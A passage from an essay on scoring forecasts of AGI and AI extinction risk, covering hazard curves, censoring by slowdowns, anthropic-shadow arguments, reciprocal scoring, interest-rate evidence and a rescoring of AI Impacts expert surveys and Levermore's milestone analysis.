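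A lesser catastrophe is easier to score because survivors could record the result. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave this a 0.35 percent chance of happening by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01 percent. If it happens, the ratio will be 35 to 1 in the experts' favor. If it doesn't, the ratio will again be only about 1.003 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor.

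### Percentages and "1 in X"

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". The second version also showed people examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

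Converting these answers into hazard curves would give an annual hazard of 1 in 1,500 for one version and about 1 in 1.2 billion for the other. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the lower curve by only 1.007 to 1, which is too little to tell which version was closer to the truth.

The effect may be smaller for people who have thought about the subject. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute argued that most of the experts had already formed considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than among the public and still matter. Even a tenfold reduction from asking for "1 in X" would matter, because it would lower the experts' forecast from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, below the superforecasters'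 0.38 percent.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasts as an academic activity but objects to governments relying on them. The wording effect supports that objection for any figure collected in only one format. A judge should ask for forecasts in both formats and, if the answers differ, publish the scores for both curves. Asking about arrival and q separately should also help, because many people's answers will then fall between 1 and 99 percent, where percentages are familiar.

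### When something else happens first

A forecast can also become impossible to score because of a competing event, such as a ban on advanced AI. Let λ₁ be the hazard of AGI, λ₂ the hazard of a ban, and S(u) the probability that neither has happened by time u. For AGI to arrive at time u, neither event can have happened before then. The probability that AGI arrives by time t, and before any ban, is therefore

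F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u)S(u)du, where S(u) = exp(−Λ₁(u) − Λ₂(u)).

If both hazards are constant, this equals λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)).

The AI Futures Project, for example, assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in its November forecast of TED-AI before 2028. The middle of the forecast's range, 50 percent, corresponds to a hazard of 0.61 per year. The next table adds a hazard for a slowdown, on the assumption that any slowdown would delay TED-AI until after 2027.

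| Hazard of a slowdown | TED-AI comes first | Slowdown comes first | Neither by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% a year | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| 50% a year | 39% | 32% | 28% |
| 100% a year | 32% | 52% | 16% |

The forecast is compatible with any of the rows, so someone who quotes the 50 percent as the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 is assuming the first row.

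Canceling such a forecast when a slowdown comes first distorts the result, because an early arrival leaves less time for a slowdown to happen. In the second row, TED-AI arrives in 53 percent of the cases that the judge doesn't cancel, and in the last row it arrives in 67 percent. A forecaster who correctly said 50 percent would seem to have forecast too low a probability. The censored log score avoids this by adding up the forecaster's hazard until the slowdown and then stopping. It also keeps the evidence from the months without an arrival before the slowdown, which canceling would discard.

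### Pauses that follow a warning

Stopping the score in this way is fair only if the slowdown was unrelated to how close AGI was. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses a similar integral for the chance that early humans learned to make scientific observations before a natural disaster wiped them out. It assumes the two events are independent, which is reasonable for asteroids and the origin of language. But a government that bans advanced AI will probably do so because something frightened it, so the ban may not be independent of how close AGI was.

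As before, A gives dangerous AI a hazard of 10 percent a year, and B gives it 2 percent. Suppose that in each of two worlds, A is right about what would happen if nobody intervened. In the first world, wars and recessions halt AI research at a rate of 8 percent a year, whatever the state of the technology. In the second, an alarming incident always occurs just before dangerous AI would arrive, and governments respond in time in 80 percent of cases. The table gives the average log score if the judge waits until either dangerous AI or a halt ends the forecast.

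| Reason for the halt | A's average penalty | B's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to AI | 1.83 | 2.28 |
| A warning that dangerous AI was close | 1.46 | 0.98 |

In the second world, dangerous AI arrives at a rate of 2 percent a year because governments prevent the other 8 percent. B scores better despite being wrong about the danger, and the governments may have acted because they believed A. Statisticians call this dependent censoring. They can't detect it from the dates of arrivals and halts, since a 10 percent hazard with successful prevention produces the same arrivals as a 2 percent hazard without prevention.

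A forecaster can make the difference clear by saying in advance whether the forecast is for the actual world or for one without a slowdown. Forecaster A might estimate that warnings have a hazard of 10 percent a year, that governments have an 80 percent chance of responding to each one, and that dangerous AI is nearly certain to arrive if they don't. All three estimates can be scored. The warnings that governments ignore are especially valuable, because only they show whether a warning meant that dangerous AI was close.

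The forecast also has to define a slowdown by its length and by which companies or countries it covers. Otherwise, a forecaster who missed a date could call any delay a slowdown. The forecast should give the hazard after a pause ends, because researchers might resume where they stopped, or find that chips and algorithms had improved during the pause and brought AGI closer.

### Extinction leaves no judge

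Unlike other competing events, extinction is also the event being forecast. If it happens, nobody will be left to credit the forecasters who gave it a high hazard. Every score anyone reads will therefore be Λ(τ), the penalty for years without extinction, which is lowest for whoever gave the lowest hazard.

If the experts' 3 percent is exactly right, AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 in 30 of every 1,000 possible worlds. In those 30, the experts would lead the superforecasters, who gave 0.38 percent, by ln(3/0.38), or 2.07, on the log score for that date. In the other 970, the superforecasters would lead by 0.027. The experts would lead by 0.036 on average across all 1,000, as a proper score requires. But people can read the scores only in the 970 worlds where humanity survives, and the superforecasters are ahead in all of them.

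A log score is proper only if the forecaster cares about the penalty in every outcome. A forecaster who cares only about penalties that others will see does best by giving extinction a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers go further and argue that survival isn't evidence of safety. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the frequency of catastrophes from the historical record will systematically underestimate those that would have killed all observers, because nobody can find such disasters in their own past. The "shadow" is the set of these missing disasters.

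Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption. It happens within a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist today, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 9 percent, so the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors' history suggests. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. They conclude that people can't use history to justify any confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction.

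Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. But if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so the Earth's survival alone doesn't show that these collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years.

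Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that nobody could discover a past event that had wiped out all life on Earth, but denies that this biases estimates of risk the way studying only surviving companies biases estimates of business failure. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post by Toby Crisford, reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which nobody dies. Suppose a catastrophe may turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky have, on average, fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But they shouldn't raise their estimate of the rate, because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

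The same cancellation occurs in the eruption model. Suppose there has been no eruption, and compare a dangerous world, where P is 0.5, with a safer one, where P is 0.1. Q is still 0.1.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world | Ratio for the safer world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 55% | 91% | 1.65 to 1 |
| Chance of no eruption, given survival | 91% | 99% | 1.09 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 |

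The full ratio is 1.8 to 1, the same as if eruptions had never threatened anyone, but someone who takes survival for granted uses only the second row and finds almost no evidence of safety.

The dispute is therefore about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. In his post, Crisford describes someone who picks one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who pulls the trigger and survives should be almost sure of holding the safer gun, and should keep it for a second round. If survival were not evidence, the player would have no reason to keep that gun, and switching would almost certainly be fatal. A commenter objected that the calculation should start from survival because people can only see histories in which they survive, but later withdrew the objection. Crisford concedes that the shadow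 argument can work if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, but he considers that choice of comparison arbitrary.

Thomas and Crisford's argument is the stronger one, at least for forecasts about AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show why the AI case is easier than the volcano case. They estimate that the yearly probability of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, because a higher rate would make humanity's 200,000 years of survival extremely unlikely. In their simplest model, allowing for the time humans needed to become capable of scientific observation changes this bound by at most a factor of about two, since people who survived a high risk of extinction by luck would usually have become observers early and would see only a short history behind them. The bound fails only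 if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time, and even then only the years before that point lose their value as evidence. Everyone who has forecast an AI catastrophe was already an observer, so every year without a catastrophe since the forecast counts as evidence.

The choice matters most for bold forecasts. Suppose one person gave extinction within ten years a 90 percent chance and another gave it 0.1 percent. If survival is evidence, ten years of it favor the second person by 10 to 1, and the judge should keep the penalty Λ(τ). If the shadow argument is right, the judge should remove that penalty, and the two people are tied. For the tournament's two groups, the dispute is whether ten years of survival favor the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1 or not at all. Survival can be evidence for the reader and still give forecasters a bad incentive, because a reader who understands the score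 knows how small the ratio is.

### Predicting other forecasters

Because outcomes provide so little evidence about extinction, some researchers score forecasters against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good track records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to try to forecast accurately, because the others will be doing the same.

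Their first study tested this on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, the researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned each person to be offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot. The scores below are standardized squared errors, so lower is better.

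| Group | Median error of the central forecast | Median error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the central forecast, rewarding forecasters for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy. For the full range, it worked slightly worse. Both methods did better than awarding prizes by lottery. But the panel consisted of 17 superforecasters who were more accurate than any of these groups, and the questions resolved within a month. Nobody knows whether a panel's view of extinction in 2100 is a good target for forecasters to match.

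In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined forecasts of deaths without any new policy, which could be compared with actual deaths, were too low. Their median was 280,000 for 2020, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

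Karger and colleagues list several other ways the method can fail. Forecasters may hold back private information that the other team won't have, or settle on an easy answer because they expect everyone else to be lazy. Of 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. People who were better at predicting others were less worried about extinction. The median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the best fifth of the superforecasters and 0.38 percent among all superforecasters. For the experts, the medians were 0.24 percent and 3 percent, although the best fifth was only five people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025)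 also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how concerned others were.

This could mean that people with good judgment see less danger, but Hadshar gives another explanation. The superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other a lot. A good reciprocal score is therefore weak evidence about extinction, and a judge shouldn't add it to a log score as if the two measured the same thing.

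Older methods also use other people's answers in place of an outcome. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Choice-matching bases part of each respondent's score on how well others who gave the same answer predicted the whole group's answers. Proxy scoring applies an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with an estimate, such as the group's combined forecast. The first two encourage people to say what they believe, which helps when the form of a question or fear of embarrassment distorts the answers. None of the three methods can show whether a belief that everyone shares is true.

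### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist can't collect on an ordinary bet about the end of the world, so the optimist has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet is a loan for 13 years at a real interest rate of ln 2/13, or 5.3 percent a year. The borrower escapes repayment if the world ends, so the loan is worth taking if the hazard he assigns to that event, λ, plus the real return he could earn by investing the money exceeds 5.3 percent a year. If Yudkowsky could earn 2 percent, accepting the bet implied a hazard of at least 3.3 percent a year, or a 35 percent chance of the end by 2030, but if he could earn 5.3 percent, accepting was no evidence of his views on AI. He may also have accepted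 for the publicity, since the sum was small.

Bets of this kind can test only forecasts of high risk. With a real return of 2 percent, the fair repayment on a $100 loan over 13 years would differ by only about 60 cents between the experts' hazard of 0.04 percent a year and the superforecasters' 0.005 percent. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to still have the money when the loan is due, even though the pessimist expects not to need savings.

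### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish extended this reasoning to the whole economy in 2023. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them much richer. In either case lenders would demand a higher return. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time, and δ is the hazard of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real rates were too low for markets to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction from AI within about thirty years.

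Unlike most people with a p(doom), investors have money at stake. But an investor who foresees extinction can profit only by borrowing and spending beforehand, or by selling long-term bonds and waiting for other investors to become worried in time for the gains to be enjoyed. Few professional investors may be willing to take that risk. And if rates did rise, the formula wouldn't identify the cause. An extra percentage point might come from an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, faster expected growth, or something unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing.

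Comparing a forecast with interest rates is also a form of reciprocal scoring, with investors as the panel, so it shows only whether the forecaster and the market agree. The comparison is informative when someone claims that the hazard of extinction is 10 percent a year, because lenders who believed that would want about ten percentage points more interest. The tournament experts' 0.04 percent would add only 0.04 percentage points, which is less than long-term rates often move in a day.

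## Rescoring the expert surveys

Many of the dates that people quote for AGI come from surveys of AI researchers. Unlike most public claims, the survey answers include probabilities, so a judge can draw a curve from them almost directly. The dates of some shorter-term forecasts in the first large survey have also already passed.

### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times.

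| Survey | Respondents | Whom AI Impacts invited |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Machine-learning researchers |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Authors at top AI venues |

The results of the fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026. Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first survey, ran a separate one with several colleagues in late 2019. Its 296 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

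AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt the common suspicion that only researchers with strong views replied to the 2023 survey. The organizers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. About 15 percent took part, and nearly all of them finished. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate, and they tend to expect advanced AI sooner, so a fuller response would probably have made the forecast dates slightly earlier. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a large regional difference, with a combined forecast for HLMI of 30 years among people who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America.

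The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which depends on what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

### Thousands of answers, one curve

Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half give the number of years until the chance of the event reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half give the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, like the Weibull, but its hazard eventually levels off instead of rising forever. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combined 1,714 answers for HLMI in this way.

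Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement. Averaging can produce a curve with a shape that no respondent had in mind. Suppose everyone's hazard rises linearly from zero, but half of a panel has a median of 10 years and the other half a median of 60. The average curve has a hazard of 3.0 percent a year in the first decade, 4.0 percent in the second and only 1.5 percent over the next two decades. The hazard falls because after twenty years without HLMI, almost all the remaining probability comes from the people who expected it late. A score for the average curve therefore measures the panel as a whole and is little evidence of how well any one member forecast.

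### Thirteen years of news

The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Counting from 2023, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.105 after four years and 0.693 after 24. The hazard is therefore nearly constant, averaging 2.6 percent a year until 2027 (0.105/4) and 2.9 percent a year over the following twenty years (0.588/20).

In 2022 the two dates were 2029 and 2060, which imply 1.5 percent a year at first and 1.9 percent afterwards. So the median moved earlier by thirteen years in little more than a year. If the 2022 respondents had kept their curve through a year without HLMI, their median would have moved later by about ten months. The new median is therefore almost fourteen years earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it. The 2022 curve, updated for that year without HLMI, gives a 35 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, and the new curve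 gives 50 percent.

The 2023 survey also reached more people, but respondents from the four added venues held similar views to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who had answered in years and found that it was very unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.0001). The AI releases between the surveys, especially ChatGPT, most likely caused the change.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. Under a constant hazard, six years without HLMI should have moved it to 2067, so the 2022 respondents expected HLMI about seven years sooner than the 2016 forecast implied.

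Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved less. Between 2022 and 2023 the median date for 32 such tasks came forward by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Because more than a year had also passed between the surveys, the average wait shrank by about two years. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, however, 15 had moved later. Some of that shift is expected, because the median date moves later as time passes without a task being achieved. The surveys also kept asking about tasks that AI had arguably mastered already, and respondents who are asked how many years a task will take have no natural way to answer "it's done".

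### Asking for a year or for a chance

In 2016, respondents who answered in years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years, while those who answered in probabilities gave it a 30 percent chance. The two answers cover the same period only because a typo changed "50 years" to "40" in the probability version of the question. The average hazard over those 40 years is ln 2/40, or 1.7 percent a year, for the first group and −ln 0.7/40, or 0.9 percent a year, for the second.

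| Question | Median answers | Average hazard between the stated points |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years? | 10% in 15 years, 50% in 40, 90% in 100 | 0.7%, then 2.4%, then 2.7% a year |
| How likely by then? | 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 | 0.1%, then 1.0%, then 1.3% a year |

The gap is widest at the start, where one curve has seven times the hazard of the other. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The same difference appeared in 2023. The 50 percent point was 17 years away for the group that answered in years and 34 years away for the group that answered in probabilities. Under a constant hazard, those figures correspond to 4.1 and 2.0 percent a year.

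Changing the question doubled the hazard, while the hazard rose by only 50 to 75% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts still shortened, since AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time and even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, is below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. But the 2047 date comes partly from combining two kinds of answer in about equal numbers. A judge should score the two curves separately.

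AI Impacts reported that asking for probabilities rather than years consistently gives later dates. The effect is less consistent for the narrower tasks in the 2016 survey. For fifteen of them, the people who answered in years put a 50 percent chance exactly ten years away. The people who answered in probabilities gave seven of those tasks less than a 50 percent chance within ten years, five exactly 50 percent and three more than 50 percent. People may find it easier to be consistent about narrow tasks, such as those involving a song or a LEGO set, than about machines that can do everything.

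### Tasks in 2047, jobs in 2116

The surveys also asked about the full automation of labor, which requires machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A system that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance only by 2116. Both figures fit a constant hazard of about 0.75 percent a year, roughly a quarter of the hazard for HLMI. At that rate, full automation has a 16 percent chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 50 percent for HLMI.

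Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and full automation questions produced such different forecasts. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople, AI researchers and whichever occupation they expected machines to master last. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Only the HLMI question also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for this to explain a seventy-year gap.

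In a third method, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Projecting that rate of progress forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

Ten years without either event would be only weak evidence about which curve to believe, favoring the full-automation curve over the HLMI curve by 1.2 to 1. An early arrival would be far more informative, especially for the first survey, in 2016. Respondents who answered in probabilities gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within twenty years and full automation 0.01 percent. If machines could do everything by 2036, the log scores would be 2.3 for the HLMI forecast and 9.2 for the full-automation forecast, where lower is better.

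Adamczewski proposes combining the two sets of answers, arguing that they concern nearly the same event. Weighting the curves equally and holding each one's final hazard constant gives a 50 percent date of around 2067. This is a reasonable summary of what the researchers told AI Impacts, but it is odd as a forecast because respondents who were asked one question were not asked the other.

### Levermore's 32 milestones

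The surveys can be tested on the narrower tasks. In March 2023, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for its 32 milestones, using the median answers of respondents who answered in years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones and calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. Levermore therefore looked for public demonstrations by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey, and counted the demonstrated tasks as feasible a year earlier, at 5.5 years.

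If a milestone had a 10 percent chance at 3 years and a 50 percent chance at 10, he rounded down and treated the forecast for year 5.5 as 10 percent, rather than drawing a curve between the two points. He rounded chances below 10 percent up to 10. He admitted that this was unfair to the experts and that a better analysis would estimate the whole distribution for each milestone. The straight-line method from earlier does this easily. For the simple Python code milestone, with dates of 3, 10 and 20 years, the cumulative hazard at 5.5 years is 0.105 + 0.588 × 2.5/7, or 0.315, so the chance is 27 percent instead of 10.

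Doing the same for all 32 milestones gives an expected total of 9.7 by February 2023, close to the 10 that Levermore counted. He had estimated about 9 by eye. The table shows how the Brier score changes if every date moves later or earlier by a factor of 1.5.

| Dates | Levermore's score | Score from fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
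| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had judged the speed of progress well and would have scored worse with either earlier or later dates. Fitted curves still support his conclusion about earlier dates, but they give almost no support to the one about later dates. Most of the loss he found for later dates seems to come from the rounding, which discards the probability that accumulates between a curve's stated points. The result also depends on which milestones are ruled to have been reached. Levermore's own 90 percent interval for that number was 7 to 15, and if the true number was 15, the experts expected far too few.

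### Right about how many, wrong about which

A forecast of 31 percent for each of the 32 milestones would have had a Brier score of 0.215. The experts scored 0.217. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31 percent was the right figure, so the experts deserve credit for coming close to it on average. But giving different tasks different probabilities did not improve their score.

To check whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random and got a much worse score, 0.31. But he shuffled only once, so that score depended partly on luck. With fitted curves, the average over every possible shuffle is 0.27, so the experts did know something about the order, but less than his shuffle suggests. They were also overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 32 probabilities would expect a score of 0.155. If the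 milestones were independent, such a forecaster would do as badly as the experts' 0.217 only about one time in twenty.

The next table groups the milestones by subject and compares how many the fitted curves predicted AI would have reached with how many Levermore judged it had reached.

| Kind of task | Milestones | Expected by February 2023 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, explaining, essays and code | 6 | 1.8 | 5 |
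| Recognizing images, speech and video | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mathematics, physics and sorting | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Translation and telephone banking | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Songs and novels | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |

Most of the forecasting error comes from two groups of milestones. The experts expected half of the game milestones to be met, but only one was, winning at poker. They expected fewer than two of the six tasks involving answers, essays and code to be met, and five were. In 2016 games were the field's great success, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol only months before, and few people foresaw how capable models trained on text would become. Levermore also found that progress in text and code was faster than forecast, while progress in games and robotics was slower.

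Angry Birds alone contributes a tenth of the total Brier penalty. The experts gave AI a 90 percent chance of beating the best human players within six years, which means 85 percent by year 5.5, and Levermore ruled that it hadn't. In general, AI was slower than the experts predicted to reach the milestones they expected soonest, and faster to reach the others. The curves predicted that AI would reach 5.3 of the eight milestones with a median of 5.5 years or less, and it reached four. They predicted 4.4 of the other 24, and it reached six.

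The 2016 respondents who answered in probabilities did slightly better on the same 32 milestones than those who answered in years. If their hazard was constant over the first ten years, they expected 8.3 milestones to be reached by February 2023, and their Brier score is 0.200. The difference from 0.217 is too small to show that asking for probabilities works better, but it doesn't support the habit of treating answers in years as standard.

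### Six milestones in December 2026

By December 2026 a little over ten years had passed since the survey, which on Levermore's convention means scoring feasibility at about 9.3 years. The table rescores six of his milestones, again with straight lines between the stated dates. For a milestone that AI reached between his evaluation and December 2026, the penalty covers the whole interval, as it did for an arrival between two panel votes. The last column gives the penalty for an imaginary forecaster who couldn't tell the tasks apart and gave all six the dates 5, 10 and 20 years, a common answer in the survey.

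| Milestone | 10, 50 and 90% dates (years) | Penalty in February 2023 | Reached by December 2026? | Experts' penalty | Same dates for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 1.31 | Yes, before February 2023 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| Translating like a fluent amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 0.47 | Yes | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| A high-scoring school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 0.52 | Yes | 1.27 | 1.19 |
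| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | 0.04 | Yes | 3.68 | 1.19 |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 0.06 | Yes, arguably | 3.30 | 1.19 |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | 0.69 | Disputable | 0.99 if yes, 2.05 if no | 1.19 if yes, 0.61 if no |

Levermore ruled against translation and the history essay only about three months after ChatGPT appeared. Today's language models do both routinely.

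The milestone was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. A laboratory that can build such a system could surely build one that matches the best undergraduates, which is all the milestone required.

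It is less clear whether AI has reached the theorem milestone, which requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which looks routine. But mathematicians had posed those problems, and a judge who insists that AI come up with the theorems would give the experts a penalty of 0.10 instead of 3.30.

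Robots can fold clothes, but the laundry milestone also requires them to match the speed and quality of the median clothing-store employee. Only a timed comparison would settle whether they do, so the table shows results for both "yes" and "no". Either answer worsens the experts' score, but "no" worsens it more because they had given laundry folding a 90 percent chance within ten years.

The two mathematics milestones, Putnam and theorem, decide the comparison. In February 2023 the experts were ahead of the imaginary forecaster on these by a total of 0.23, because they had rightly given both a low chance of coming early. By December 2026 they were behind by 4.6. A Weibull curve through the first two Putnam dates gives the same penalty of 3.7 as the straight-line method, so the straight-line method didn't cause the deficit. On the other three tasks that AI has clearly mastered, the experts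 are ahead by 0.5.

These six milestones are a biased sample of the 32. AI has reached most of them, so the table favors forecasters who expected early dates, and its total shouldn't replace Levermore's figure for the whole set. The total does show how much his evaluation date mattered. In early 2023, for example, the experts' view of mathematics looked like one of their better forecasts.

### A Millennium problem in 2054

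According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

If the hazard is constant, a median of 2054 means a hazard of 2.3 percent a year and a 4 percent chance by September 2026, which gives a log score of 3.2 for that date. If the hazard rises linearly from zero, as it might for someone who thought the problem needed decades of preparatory work, the chance is only 0.24 percent and the log score is 6.0. Judges who know only the median can't tell which curve the forecaster meant, but the forecast scores badly on both.

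*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, those figures imply hazards of about 11 and 2.3 percent a year. The most doubtful quarter of the panel therefore held roughly the same view as the median researcher in the 2024 survey. The solution favors an expert who said 81 percent over one who said 30 percent by nearly 5 to 1.

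### Pace, shape and order

These forecasts were most clearly wrong about the order of the tasks. In 2016 the median answers had AI folding laundry almost thirty years before it matched the best Putnam entrants, and put Angry Birds before both. AI can now match those entrants, but whether it has reached the laundry milestone is still debatable. The experts seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, or by what AI had recently been good at, and neither predicted the order well.

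The experts predicted the overall pace of progress well up to February 2023, if Levermore's rulings are about right. Their forecasts for mathematics were much too slow, and they made the same error in 2024 despite having far more evidence. It is unclear whether their forecasts have been too slow overall since 2023, because nobody has recently ruled on some of the milestones, including most of those for games and robots.

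The curves were also too steep. Seven of the milestones had dates of exactly 5, 10 and 15 years. This implies a hazard of 2 percent a year until year 5, 12 percent until year 10 and 32 percent until year 15, as though each task might run late but would certainly be finished. The same respondents' curve for HLMI is much flatter. Steep curves increase the penalty for putting tasks in the wrong order, because each task scores well only if it arrives within a short period. A forecaster who is unsure which tasks will come first should use flatter curves for all of them. The two faults are hard to distinguish using the outcomes alone, since both make the early tasks look late and the late ones early.

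### What the medians leave out

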